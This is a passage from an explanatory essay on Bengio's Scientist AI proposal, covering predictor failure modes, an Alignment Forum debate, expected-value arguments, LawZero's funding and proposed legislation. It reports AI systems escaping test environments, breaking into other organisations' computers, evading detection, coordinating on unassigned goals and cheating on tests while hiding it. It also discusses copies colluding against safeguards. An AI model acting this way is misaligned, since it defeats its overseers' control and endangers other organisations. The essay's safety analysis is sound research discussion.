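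This helps against plans that depend on remembering earlier steps. However, a network could consistently underestimate one kind of harm without any memory, because it uses the same parameters for every question. The loss might not reveal this, since ten thousand wrong answers among a trillion questions would hardly change the average. The design requires training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, which makes errors there more visible, but a network that was wrong about only a few of those questions would still look almost perfect.

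### Self-fulfilling predictions

A predictor can also acquire something like a goal if training rewards it for being right about events it influences. Suppose it forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a probability of 0.99, customers panic and the bank fails with probability 0.99. If it publishes 0.10, they stay calm and the probability of failure is 0.10. Both forecasts are honest in that each is correct once people have heard it.

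Now suppose developers score the forecasts by what happens, using the logarithmic loss. The average loss is

−(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.06

for the alarming forecast and 0.33 for the calm one. Training would therefore favour the forecast that ruins the bank, because a near-certain disaster is easier to predict than an uncertain recovery. Nobody gave the predictor a preference for bank failures, only a reward for accuracy.

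Consequence-invariant training removes this reward by separating the forecast from the choice of what to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training the predictor to estimate how likely an event would be if the predictor published a given answer, for many different answers. Here it should output 0.99 for a published figure of 0.99, and 0.10 for a published figure of 0.10. Training doesn't reward it for favouring either figure. The scaffold then chooses which one to publish, and a rule that minimised predicted harm would select 0.10.

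This seems to deal with the incentive, provided the predictor can answer such hypothetical questions accurately. Fornasiere and colleagues call that an open problem. The predictor's training data will contain few records of what happened after it published a forecast, and none of what would have happened if it had published a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. It is uncertain whether what the predictor learns from these situations would carry over to bank runs, but a mistake here would be an ordinary error rather than a sign that the predictor had a goal.

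### Answers that leave out what the model knows

The design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, so a predictor might work something out internally and still not report it. Suppose it checks software for hidden back doors that let intruders in. In nearly all its training data, a program has a back door exactly when a careful reviewer would find one. The predictor could therefore learn to answer whether a reviewer would find a back door when asked whether there is one. Its answers would look right until it met a back door too subtle for any reviewer to find, which is the kind of case where a guardrail for superhuman agents would be most needed.

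Bengio and colleagues rely on varied data to keep the network from confusing whether a program is secure with whether it passes review. Some programs in the records will have passed review and later let intruders in, and a network that confused the two would explain those cases badly. This should help wherever the truth eventually comes out, but the records can't include back doors that nobody discovered.

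The paper's standard for caution applies only to the answers, so a predictor could meet it while keeping some conclusions in its hidden layers. The authors argue that safety doesn't require fully solving this problem, because concealed knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors about harm. But a network that confused the truth with reviewers' opinions would make such errors, all of them approvals of harms that reviewers would miss. The authors count such a network as dangerous and assume it is rare, so their argument again depends on R_shell and C_bad being small.

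### When the posterior is wrong about the danger

The theorem defines danger by the posterior's own probabilities, so it offers no protection from hazards that the data don't reveal. In the 1930s, even a perfect reasoner with all the available evidence would have had little reason to suspect that the new CFC refrigerants would damage the ozone layer. A predictor that approved them would have been safe by the theorem's definition.

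Bengio and colleagues call this a credible question that their theorems don't settle. They have to assume that using the exact posterior behind the guardrail would keep the total risk within the designers' limit. They also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the result.

The posterior itself might come to explain the data by supposing that a hidden malicious agent is at work. The authors reply that believing in such an agent is different from being one. An honest predictor would forecast the harm the agent was likely to do, which would make the guardrail stricter. This argument is convincing for the exact posterior, but a trained network only approximates it. The authors treat any failure to report the danger as another deviation that should be rare.

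A predictor could stay free of goals and still approve a disastrous action because it misjudged an unfamiliar hazard. Agents trained by other methods would make such mistakes too.

### The debate on the Alignment Forum

Researchers had raised some of these doubts in 2025, when Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of their first paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research. One critic liked the direction but thought the paper drew "an overly sharp distinction between agentic and non-agentic systems". The paper had used a chess engine as an example of a goal-directed system. The critic pointed out that one could easily train a network to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would become a player as soon as someone treated its outputs as moves.

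A defender of the approach, who stressed that the paper represented Bengio's views rather than their own, replied that agency depends on what training selects for, which is a matter of degree. At one extreme, a system acts several times a second for years and learns from a company's share price. Training a language model by reinforcement learning is far from that extreme, because the tasks are shorter and less connected to the outside world. At the other extreme, the training score depends directly on the system's answers and not on what they cause. The defender accepted that an agent could arise by accident even there, but saw no reason to think this as likely as at the first extreme.

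The critic agreed that agency was a spectrum and that the proposals probably moved systems away from it. Another commenter suggested that a system becomes an agent when someone acts on its advice. The defender answered that a truthful predictor's outputs, unlike an agent's, don't depend on how people will respond to them. In the chess example, suppose a parent uses the classifier to find bad moves in order to lose to a child. A classifier that only reports quality would rate the moves as before, but one with the goal of winning would start rating good moves as bad so that the parent would play them.

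The 2026 paper partly answers the complaint about the sharp line. It bases its safety argument on how training selects predictors, and it bounds a probability instead of classifying the system as an agent or a non-agent.

The critic's other main objection was that basically all the proposed safeguards "look like they break down with superhuman capabilities". To predict deceptive agents, a system needs knowledge of how deception works, which it might apply to itself. Several copies might collude to defeat the safeguard of asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. If several theories fit the data, a superintelligent system might choose the one whose answers suited it, and people couldn't tell.

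In the later design, choosing a convenient theory would be an error, because the posterior averages over all the theories, weighted by their probability. But nobody can calculate the posterior, so people might still not notice the error. The paper's guarantees also don't cover several predictors that might collude. The objection therefore still stands for a system much more capable than its overseers. Knowing how to deceive doesn't give a network a reason to do it, but training might, and the evidence that it wouldn't is weakest for the most capable networks.

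Another commenter suggested that if training that avoids goals needs more computation to produce a system that can, say, cure cancer, the extra computation might bring some agency back. As an illustration, the commenter imagined repeatedly picking a network's weights at random until the loss was low, and doubted that anyone would consider this safer than ordinary training. In terms of the 2026 theorem, this procedure would make C_bad equal to 1, so the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most R_shell. People who would distrust a network found this way are in effect doubting that R_shell is small, and the theorem gives no reason to think it is.

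## Why might trying be worthwhile even at modest odds?

Bengio's case for attempting Scientist AI doesn't depend on it being likely to succeed. He told 80,000 Hours that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable to him, and that with stakes this high it would be "irrational not to give it a shot", even without a guarantee. He added that it would be foolish to put all the money for safety into one approach. In 2025, he and his colleagues had appealed to the precautionary principle, which calls for care with anything that might do extreme harm, even if nobody knows how likely that is.

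Bengio makes three arguments. The expected-value argument weighs the attempt's average benefits against its downsides. The precautionary argument is that we should be cautious when the probability of disaster is unknown. The argument for spreading bets is that relying on several approaches is safer than relying on one. Each has its own assumptions, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

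### What odds do proponents give?

Neither Bengio nor LawZero appears to have published a probability that the project will succeed. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Bengio as "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible, and "more and more confident" that people can build it in a reasonable number of years. In October 2026, Bengio wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that he had "never been more confident" that LawZero was on a path to AI that stays under human control.

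These statements are mostly about whether such a system is possible and how long it would take to build. Someone could be almost certain that it is possible and still doubt that anyone will use it in time. The 99.999 per cent that Bengio mentioned in his interview with 80,000 Hours is the level of safety from deception he thinks superintelligence requires, not his estimate of the chance of achieving it.

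Bengio also declined to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because nobody has the data to calculate it, although Wiblin recalled him putting it at 20 per cent in 2023. But in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he breaks the danger into four conditional probabilities and invites readers to supply their own values. One is the chance that existing defences would protect people if someone had already set a dangerous AI loose. Readers can estimate the project's chance of success in the same way.

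### The expected-value argument

Trying pays if

p × D > c + h,

where p is the chance of success and D is how far success would lower the probability of catastrophe. The cost has two parts. Diverting effort from other safety work raises the probability of catastrophe by c, and spreading knowledge that helps people build more capable AI raises it by h.

All the numbers in the examples that follow are illustrative. Suppose D is 10 percentage points, c is 0.2 and h is 0.1. The break-even chance of success is then

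p = (0.2 + 0.1) / 10 = 3 per cent.

Someone who was 95 per cent sure that the project would fail could therefore still support it. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected benefit would be a 1-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe, compared with the 0.3 points added by the attempt. With a 1 per cent chance, the expected reduction would be only 0.1 points, so the attempt would make catastrophe slightly more likely overall.

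High stakes alone can't settle whether trying is worthwhile, because both sides of the inequality measure the risk of the same catastrophe. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the benefit of trying would be ten times as great, but so would the harm from diverting effort and spreading capabilities, and the break-even chance would still be 3 per cent. Severity matters a great deal when weighing a reduction in risk against money or convenience, but it can't show that one way of reducing the risk is better than another.

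Wiblin raised a version of this problem with Bengio, describing the way many safety researchers think about their work. Suppose the current risk of disaster is 50 per cent, and fixing the worst problems with today's systems would cut it by 40 points, to 10 per cent. A much better method that took the risk from 10 per cent to zero would remove only 10 more points, so it would be a quarter as valuable.

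Bengio replied that "in the logarithm domain, it's infinitely better", since no number of tenfold reductions brings a risk to zero. But a logarithmic scale is a poor guide to how much a reduction is worth. Cutting a risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and from 0.01 per cent to 0.001 per cent are both tenfold reductions, but the first removes 9 percentage points and the second removes 0.009.

Bengio's reply makes more sense if the risk recurs. If each of five successive generations of AI carried a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A method that permanently removed the risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 41 percentage points, compared with 10 if the risk arose only once.

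He also answered that people can do both kinds of work, and that his approach would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. This is the better reply, but it depends on c being small. If the attempt drew enough good researchers away from fixing current systems to raise the remaining risk from 10 to 11 per cent, c would be 1 point and the break-even chance would rise to 11 per cent.

### How quickly the odds shrink

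A 3 per cent threshold sounds easy to pass, but the project has to meet several conditions. Suppose the predictor has a 0.5 chance of staying free of goals. If it does, it has a 0.3 chance of being capable enough, then a 0.4 chance of being ready in time, and finally a 0.5 chance that the people who matter adopt it. The chance of success is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03,

or exactly 3 per cent. None of the four numbers looks hopeless, yet together they only just reach the break-even point.

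Small disagreements about each condition can therefore change the result a lot. Someone who gave every condition a 50 per cent chance would get 6.25 per cent, about twice what is needed. The post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expresses doubts that the design would avoid the alignment failures of agents and that the method would work. A reader who found this persuasive and halved the first two probabilities would get 0.75 per cent, a quarter of the threshold.

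Multiplying can also make the odds look worse than they are if the conditions tend to hold together. Suppose there is an even chance that governments slow AI development down. If they do, the predictor has a 0.7 chance of being ready in time and a 0.8 chance of adoption. If they don't, the chances are 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.4 and 0.5, as before, and their product is 0.20. But the real chance of getting both is

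(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.29,

which raises the overall chance of success from 3 to about 4.4 per cent. In this example nearly all the hope lies in the world where governments act, so the project would be a supplement to regulation and not much of a substitute for it.

### Partial success and anytime preparedness

The project might fall short of its main aim and still be useful for one of the easier jobs proposed for it. So far we have assumed that it either succeeds completely or achieves nothing. To allow for partial success, one can multiply the probability of each outcome by the reduction in risk it would bring, then add up the results.

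Bengio and colleagues planned for partial success from the start. Because nobody knows when AI agents will become powerful enough to escape control, they proposed working on projects of different ambition at the same time, so that the best result so far is always ready for use. They called this "anytime preparedness". Under their plan, a guardrail would come first and a predictor trained from scratch would come later.

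Suppose the early guardrail has a 0.8 chance of being ready in time and, if it is, a 0.25 chance of working and being widely used. Suppose also that its success would lower the risk of catastrophe by only 1 point. Its expected benefit is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.2 points, two thirds of the 0.3 points needed to justify the whole project. The full version would need only a 1 per cent chance of success to provide the rest.

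LawZero has since moved further in this direction, accepting weaker assurances of safety in exchange for a better chance of having something ready. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio says LawZero has shifted its research towards shorter-term goals because he now expects trouble sooner. It wants to show that a different kind of training can avoid producing systems that cheat at their tasks and hide it.

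People could also learn from failure. If a network developed goals despite never being rewarded for the effects of its answers, researchers would know that avoiding such rewards isn't enough. Governments would have a stronger reason to limit how capable AI becomes, since one of the main hopes for making it safe would have failed.

Being able to stop early is probably worth more. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions of dollars should be enough for a proof of concept, which could persuade others to pay for a full-scale system. Suppose this early stage accounts for 0.03 points of the 0.3-point cost and has a 10 per cent chance of a good result. If the result were bad, everyone would stop. If it were good, the full project would have a 30 per cent chance of success.

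The overall chance of success is still 3 per cent, so the expected benefit is still 0.3 points. But nine times out of ten nobody pays for the later stages, so the expected cost falls to

0.03 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.057 points.

A project that only broke even as a single commitment now has an expected benefit about five times its expected cost. Even if the early stage wrongly rejected half the cases where the full project was worth pursuing, the expected benefit would be 0.15 points and the expected cost about 0.04.

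This works only if people stop after a bad result, and if small experiments help predict how large systems behave. Bengio thinks people in any organisation, himself included, tend to become too optimistic about their own work. LawZero would therefore benefit from deciding in advance which results would make it give up.

### Precaution

The precautionary argument doesn't rely on estimating probabilities. In the interview, Bengio said the chance of catastrophe might be 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent or 90 per cent, and that respected people disagree. He thinks society should accept that it doesn't know and act carefully. Bengio and colleagues point out that people have already applied the precautionary principle to experiments that could make viruses more dangerous and to proposals for deliberately altering the climate. They also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance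 of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10 per cent.

They take precaution to mean assessing risks before taking them and not experimenting in ways that could be catastrophic. This is a reason to slow down or stop developing powerful agents. It supports building Scientist AI only if people will keep developing powerful AI anyway, or if they would stop more readily given a safe alternative.

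Bengio, in *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, compares AI development to driving a family up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, and Scientist AI to headlights and guardrails. Developers, like the driver, can also slow down at once, which helps whether or not Scientist AI is ever built. Scientist AI helps only if it works and is ready before the danger arrives, so whether to invest in it still depends on the odds.

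The principle applies to Scientist AI as well. A full-scale predictor would be a new and very capable system, and its safety would rest on assumptions that nobody has tested at that scale. In his October essay, Bengio wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this would rule out his own project, since he promises only a very small probability of harm. He presumably means that the risks companies are now taking are far too high. That claim is easier to defend, but it requires someone to say what level would be low enough.

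Taking a weighted average of the estimates also accounts for ignorance, without a separate principle. Someone who gave equal weight to Bengio's three figures would have an average estimate of about 30 per cent, nearly all of it due to the highest figure, 90 per cent. If success would remove half of that risk, D would be about 15 points and the break-even chance of success would be 2 per cent. But if they gave the highest figure a weight of one in a hundred and split the rest equally, the average would be about 1.4 per cent and the break-even chance would be over 40 per cent. Uncertainty about the danger therefore favours trying only for people who give the high estimates substantial weight.

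### Spreading bets

The current approach is to find and fix faults in agents. Bengio expects a sufficiently clever system to evade every fix, though he admits that he can't prove this. His argument for trying more than one approach requires only that the current one might fail and that his might still work if it does.

The value of the extra bet depends heavily on whether the two approaches would fail together. Suppose current methods have a 60 per cent chance of working. If they fail, there is a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the overall risk is 0.4 × 25 per cent = 10 per cent. Suppose also that Scientist AI has a 3 per cent chance of success, and that success would prevent any catastrophe.

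| When Scientist AI would succeed | Risk it would remove on average |
|---|---|
| Only when current methods also work | 0 points |
| Equally often whether or not they work | 0.3 points |
| Only when current methods fail | 0.75 points |

Current methods mostly try to correct goals that training has already produced, while Bengio wants training that doesn't produce them. If reinforcement learning is the main source of danger, his approach could work where the others fail. But both use large neural networks that nobody fully understands. If such networks tend to develop goals however people train them, both approaches could fail.

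Adding to an approach that is already well funded also achieves less. The companies have presumably tried most of the obvious fixes to their own systems, so one more researcher may add little there but could make a noticeable difference to a small field.

These arguments could also support other approaches to safe AI. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he saw few alternatives to the companies' approach, but he mentioned research on AI with complete mathematical proofs of safety and on having AI systems debate each other so that people can find flaws in their reasoning. In his essay with the mountain road, he also calls for other projects to develop complementary safeguards. Scientist AI's share of a good portfolio could be large, small or zero, depending on how it compares with these other approaches.

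The bet may also be good for society but bad for a particular company. Wiblin pointed out that if a leading developer moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI and the project failed, it could fall behind its main rival. A company already behind would have less to lose, and might overtake the others if the project succeeded. Bengio found this plausible but would prefer a coalition of governments to pay, since everyone would benefit from the safety.

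### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Arguments that weigh a small chance of success against an enormous disaster can resemble Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment about how expected value can go wrong. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save 10²⁰ lives in return. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in 10¹⁵. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected 100,000 lives saved, so it seems you should hand over the wallet. If you still refuse, he can promise to save more people.

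The case for Scientist AI doesn't depend on odds anywhere near that small. If the attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success, and success would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, it has about one chance in 330 of preventing a catastrophe. People wear seat belts and buy insurance because of smaller chances than that. The stakes don't have to be astronomical either. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, one chance in 330 of preventing it saves about 24 million lives in expectation, without counting future generations.

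The inequality also sets a minimum chance of success. Success can lower the probability of catastrophe by at most 100 percentage points, so if the attempt itself raises that probability by 0.3 points, it needs at least a 0.3 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. A one-in-a-million chance would be too small, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Within a few years, experiments on small models could also raise or lower the estimated chance of success, whereas the mugger offers no evidence and nobody can check his powers.

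Some of Bengio's remarks come closer to Pascal's mugging. Explaining why he wouldn't name a probability of catastrophe, he said he would be unhappy with any risk above 10⁻²⁰. But if the risk were one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be less than 0.01, and spending billions of dollars to reduce it further would make no sense. He was probably exaggerating for effect, and his argument doesn't depend on it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that even a 5 per cent chance of everyone dying is cause for extreme alarm. A 5 per cent chance is far too high for this to count as a mugging.

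A single donor or researcher has a much smaller chance of preventing the catastrophe than the whole effort does. If 300 people contributed equally, each would have about one chance in 100,000 of preventing it, but each would also supply only a small part of the money and work.

### What if the default risk is low?

Success can't remove more risk than there is to begin with. In the main example, D was 10 points, which would be half of a 20 per cent default risk (the risk if nobody made the attempt). If the default risk were 2 per cent and success still halved it, D would be 1 point. With the same downsides, the project would then need a 30 per cent chance of success to be worth trying. If the default risk were 0.5 per cent, the attempt would do more harm than good even if it were certain to succeed.

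This overstates the problem somewhat, because the harms of trying would probably shrink too. Other safety work would have less risk to reduce, so diverting effort from it would do less damage. If every term shrank to a tenth, the break-even chance would still be 3 per cent. But the benefit would be only a tenth as large, while a full-scale system would still cost billions of dollars. The lower the default risk, the more likely the money could do more good elsewhere.

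The best recent evidence about the default risk comes from incidents in 2026. According to Boursorama's *IA: 225 chercheurs réclament des "changements immédiats"*, AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of closed environments and broke into other organisations' computers. In the most serious case, OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform that stores AI models. In his September post, Bengio wrote that agents had also tried to avoid detection and had coordinated towards goals nobody gave them. He expects such behaviour to worsen as AI becomes more capable, unless developers change how they train it.

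Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, disagrees. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* reports that he attributes the incidents to engineering failures rather than to any existential risk from AI. The open letter that Bengio and Hinton signed in response to the incidents partly supports him. According to Boursorama, its signatories said that more robust procedures could have prevented the incidents. But they also called for better alignment, meaning better ways to make AI behave as intended, and warned that future incidents would do much more damage without changes.

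The incidents are therefore real but limited evidence. They show that leading developers can lose control of their agents, which some people had doubted, but every incident fell far short of a catastrophe. If someone gives equal weight to a pessimistic view that puts the default risk at 38 per cent and an optimistic view that puts it at 2 per cent, their average is 20 per cent. If incidents like these were twice as likely under the pessimistic view as under the optimistic one, the pessimistic view's weight would rise to two thirds and the average to 26 per cent. If success would still remove half of the risk, D would rise from 10 percentage points to 13.

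But the same incidents led Bengio to tell CBS News that things could go wrong earlier than he had expected, which leaves less time to build an alternative. If the chance of being ready in time fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the overall chance of success would fall from 3 to 2.25 per cent. The expected benefit would then be 0.0225 × 13 = 0.29 points, almost the same as before the incidents.

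## What could make the attempt a poor bet?

Someone can accept that Scientist AI might work and still think that trying to build it is a mistake. The attempt is worthwhile when p × D is greater than c + h, where p is the chance of success, D is the reduction in risk that success would bring, c is the harm from diverting effort from other safety work, and h is the harm from helping people build dangerous agents. A critic therefore has to argue for a lower p or D, or a higher c or h.

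### Too little money, too late

LawZero started in June 2025 with about US$30 million. Be Giant reports $40 million, which is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. A grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The funding from Canada and Germany is much larger, but LawZero (2026) describes it as "up to" C$300 million (about US$216 million if a Canadian dollar is worth 72 US cents), so the final amount could be lower. That funding has to pay for more researchers and computing power, and for expansion into Europe with an office in Berlin.

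Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about US$725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the two governments' US$216 million for LawZero in less than three hours. This comparison exaggerates LawZero's funding problem, because the companies are buying buildings and chips that will run many models for years, while LawZero needs only one full-scale training run. But Bengio expects that run to cost billions. At US$3 billion, the governments' money would cover 7 per cent of it, even if LawZero spent nothing on staff.

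The cost also depends on whether the predictor has to match the leading systems or only reach a fixed level of ability. Suppose matching the leaders costs US$3 billion today and that cost doubles every year, while better chips and methods halve the cost of reaching any fixed level each year. In two years, a system as able as today's leaders would cost US$0.75 billion, but matching the leaders of that time would cost US$12 billion. Delay is therefore a much bigger problem for a guardrail, which has to keep up with the agents it checks, than for a system that helps chemists choose experiments.

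Delay also hurts the ambitious version, a full-scale predictor, proportionally more than the early version, a guardrail. Suppose uncontrolled agents are equally likely to become dangerous in any of the next eight years. A guardrail ready after one year has a seven in eight chance of being in time, and a full-scale predictor ready after five years has a three in eight chance. If both are a year late, those chances fall to six in eight and two in eight, so the guardrail loses a seventh of its chance and the predictor loses a third.

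Bengio responds that LawZero doesn't have to repeat the companies' research. He told 80,000 Hours that his method works with any network design, so LawZero can use whatever the companies discover about improving memory or helping models learn after release. Retraining existing open models should also save money. But some of the companies' recent progress won't carry over, because it comes from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which consequence-invariant training rules out.

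Bengio hopes donors, governments or AI laboratories will fund the full-scale version, TRT World reports. Governments have been surprisingly easy to persuade. Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation in February 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). They committed the money seven months later, although LawZero had not yet shown a working product. The next backer would have to provide more than ten times as much, and would probably want to see results first.

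Companies may be harder to convince. Wiblin worried that they were working so frantically that they might not notice even very good results. Bengio shared this concern, but he hopes that public pressure, and laws that make companies liable for harm, will eventually make investing in safety profitable in the short term.

### Would people listen to it?

A predictor that is ready in time could still fail to change what people do. In an online discussion of Bengio's interview, one participant imagined asking a slightly superhuman Scientist AI whether a plan for controlling superintelligence would end in disaster, and getting the answer "88.5%". The participant would be optimistic if people used such a system and held back more dangerous approaches.

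A sceptic replied that most of the benefit came from holding back the dangerous approaches. Without that restraint, the sceptic expected a few people to ask whether their plan was safe and drop it if the answer was no. Many would skip that question and ask the Scientist AI how to build superintelligence. Many others would decide that they had to build it before reckless people did, and would go ahead with a plan that had an 88.5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

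People in the last group aren't necessarily stupid. Suppose one company's plan has an 88.5 per cent chance of disaster and its rival's has a 99 per cent chance. If the first company is certain that the rival will go ahead, it can lower the risk by going first. Both would be far safer if neither went ahead, but neither can stop the other just by forecasting the risk honestly.

If both companies believed the forecast, the rival would have much less reason to race, because it would see that its own plan was almost certain to kill everyone, including its staff. That trust would be hard to establish if, for example, a Chinese company had to rely on a forecast from an American system. The rival might also dismiss the forecast because it was unwelcome, as people often do with forecasts from human experts.

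Another objection in the same discussion was that advice is worth less than action in a direct contest. An army whose system tells soldiers where to aim is at a disadvantage against one whose machines aim and fire by themselves. A scaffold could let the predictor act too, but its guardrail would slow the predictor down, and a losing general might switch the guardrail off.

These objections lower the odds of success, because success requires people to use the system and act on its warnings. They apply less to a guardrail that a bank adds to its own AI agents, since the bank benefits from avoiding mistakes whatever its competitors do.

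### Would the law make room for it?

Laws against dangerous agents would make adoption much more likely. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes restricting highly autonomous general AI by law while still allowing AI tools. A non-agentic predictor would be legal under such a law and would no longer have to compete with the most capable agents.

The most ambitious AI bill in the US Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, would probably outlaw even a harmless superhuman predictor. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system doesn't need goals to meet this definition, which also covers AI that people could "easily" modify to reach that level.

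The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The restriction might rule out using a predictor to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, one of the main uses Bengio has in mind.

The bill would also pause work on less capable systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. The House version generally covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the limit. LawZero could therefore train its small models from scratch under such a rule. But the pause also forbids fine-tuning, so LawZero could not retrain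 an existing model above the limit, even to make it more honest.

An American ban would not directly bind LawZero, which is based in Canada, but it would apply to the American companies that Bengio hopes will build the full-scale version. The bill would also make it US policy to seek the same ban worldwide.

These measures are not law. Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 23 September 2026, Greg Casar introduced the House bill the next day, and both went to committees. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the proposal but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

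The bill's odds may have improved since then. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. But the Trump administration opposes heavy regulation and has ruled out mandatory licensing for new models. Overriding a presidential veto would take two thirds of each chamber.

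Strong laws would also reduce the risk that Scientist AI is meant to remove. In the earlier example, the project had an 8.4 per cent chance of success if governments slowed AI development down and a 0.3 per cent chance if they didn't. With an even chance of each and D at 10 points throughout, the expected benefit was about 0.44 points. Now suppose that a slowdown would itself cut the default risk from 20 per cent to 5, so that halving what remained would remove only 2.5 points. The expected benefit becomes

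(0.084 × 2.5 + 0.003 × 10) / 2 = 0.12 points,

which is less than the 0.3 points of harm from trying. If the harm also fell to a quarter during a slowdown, it would average about 0.19 points, still more than the benefit. The worlds in which the project is most likely to succeed may be the ones that need it least.

But a slowdown may not last. If companies resumed the race after five years, the risk would return, and a safe alternative developed in the meantime would be worth far more than 2.5 points. People might also be more willing to keep the limits in place if they had a safe system to use instead.

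### What else could the same people do?

The size of c depends largely on what LawZero's researchers and donors would otherwise have done. Suppose LawZero hires 50 people, each of whom could have lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 points through other safety work. Then c is 0.5, and with h at 0.1 and D at 10, the project needs a 6 per cent chance of success to be worth trying. If only 10 of them would otherwise have worked on safety, c is 0.1 and the required chance falls to 2 per cent.

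Funding LawZero probably took more away from other safety work at first than it does now. Its early backers included the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund other work on AI risk. Canada and Germany seem to have had reasons besides safety for funding it. In LawZero's announcement, Canadian ministers mentioned jobs and domestic industry, and ministers from both countries mentioned sovereignty. Without LawZero, much of their money might have gone to ordinary technology projects. But LawZero can still use it to hire people away from other safety work.

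Bengio himself has named other useful work that such people could do. He told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers should prioritize experiments that would convince the public that AI systems can have goals nobody chose. He isn't working on this because he wants to finish Scientist AI as quickly as possible. He also wants more research on verifying treaties, which could reduce the risk even if every kind of powerful AI turned out to be unsafe.

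His own time may be the project's hardest resource to replace. He had spoken to at least a dozen governments in the previous year, and found that officials usually changed their minds only after hours of almost one-to-one conversation. Few people are well enough known to get those hours. He spends the rest of his time on Scientist AI, so if his meetings with ministers do more good than his mathematics, the project takes up time he could use better, which its budget doesn't show. But having a technical proposal may also help him get the meetings, since it lets him offer governments a plan to support as well as a warning.

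For many researchers, the main alternative is making existing agents safer. Wiblin's best guess is that Anthropic's safety work is more likely than not to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. If he is right, moving people away from that work could do real damage. But Bengio told CBS News that even the safety staff at AI companies are "in some ways" contributing to a dangerous race. On his view, a researcher who leaves one of those companies for LawZero may reduce the risk before achieving anything there, which would make c negative for that person.

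Which of them is right depends on whether safety staff mostly make dangerous systems safer or mostly make it possible to sell them, which probably varies by team. For example, a researcher who discovers that a model cheats on its tests is harder to spare than one who makes it slightly more polite.

### Could it speed up dangerous agents?

If Scientist AI turns out as capable as Bengio expects, companies that want to build agents could use the same methods. A company could train a model on LawZero's rewritten data to teach it more about the causes of events, then use reinforcement learning to give it goals. This could produce a more capable agent without Scientist AI's safety.

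Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that knowledge of the world is a large part of what a general agent needs, so better predictors could help considerably in building one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's short-term plans include releasing its program for rewriting data, and he has already published the theory. LawZero could not easily take either back. Speaking to CBS News about the leading companies, he warned that others can copy methods and that models can leak, and both could happen to LawZero too.

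One way to estimate h is from the preparation time that would be lost. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 point. If LawZero's work brought dangerous agents forward by a month, h would be about 0.08 points, slightly less than in the main example. If it brought them forward by six months, h would be 0.5 points. With c at 0.2, the project would need a 7 per cent chance of success to be worth trying, rather than 3 per cent.

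A high estimate of the design's capability therefore counts both for and against trying. It raises p, because people are more likely to use a capable system, but it also raises h. The worst case is a method that greatly improves prediction but fails to keep goals out, because companies could still use the better predictor.

There are reasons to expect h to be small. The companies employ far more researchers than LawZero and might soon find the same improvements themselves, in which case LawZero would bring those improvements forward only slightly. The new training objective may also be no better than the usual one at producing capable models, which would leave the companies little to copy. If it is better, some companies might adopt the whole design, including the parts that make it safer.

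LawZero could reduce h further by keeping its most useful methods secret, but then outsiders couldn't check its claims, and LawZero would find it harder to persuade anyone to pay for a full-scale system. As a compromise, it could publish its honesty tests and safety theory but share its training methods only with governments and selected researchers.

### Who decides what it is for?

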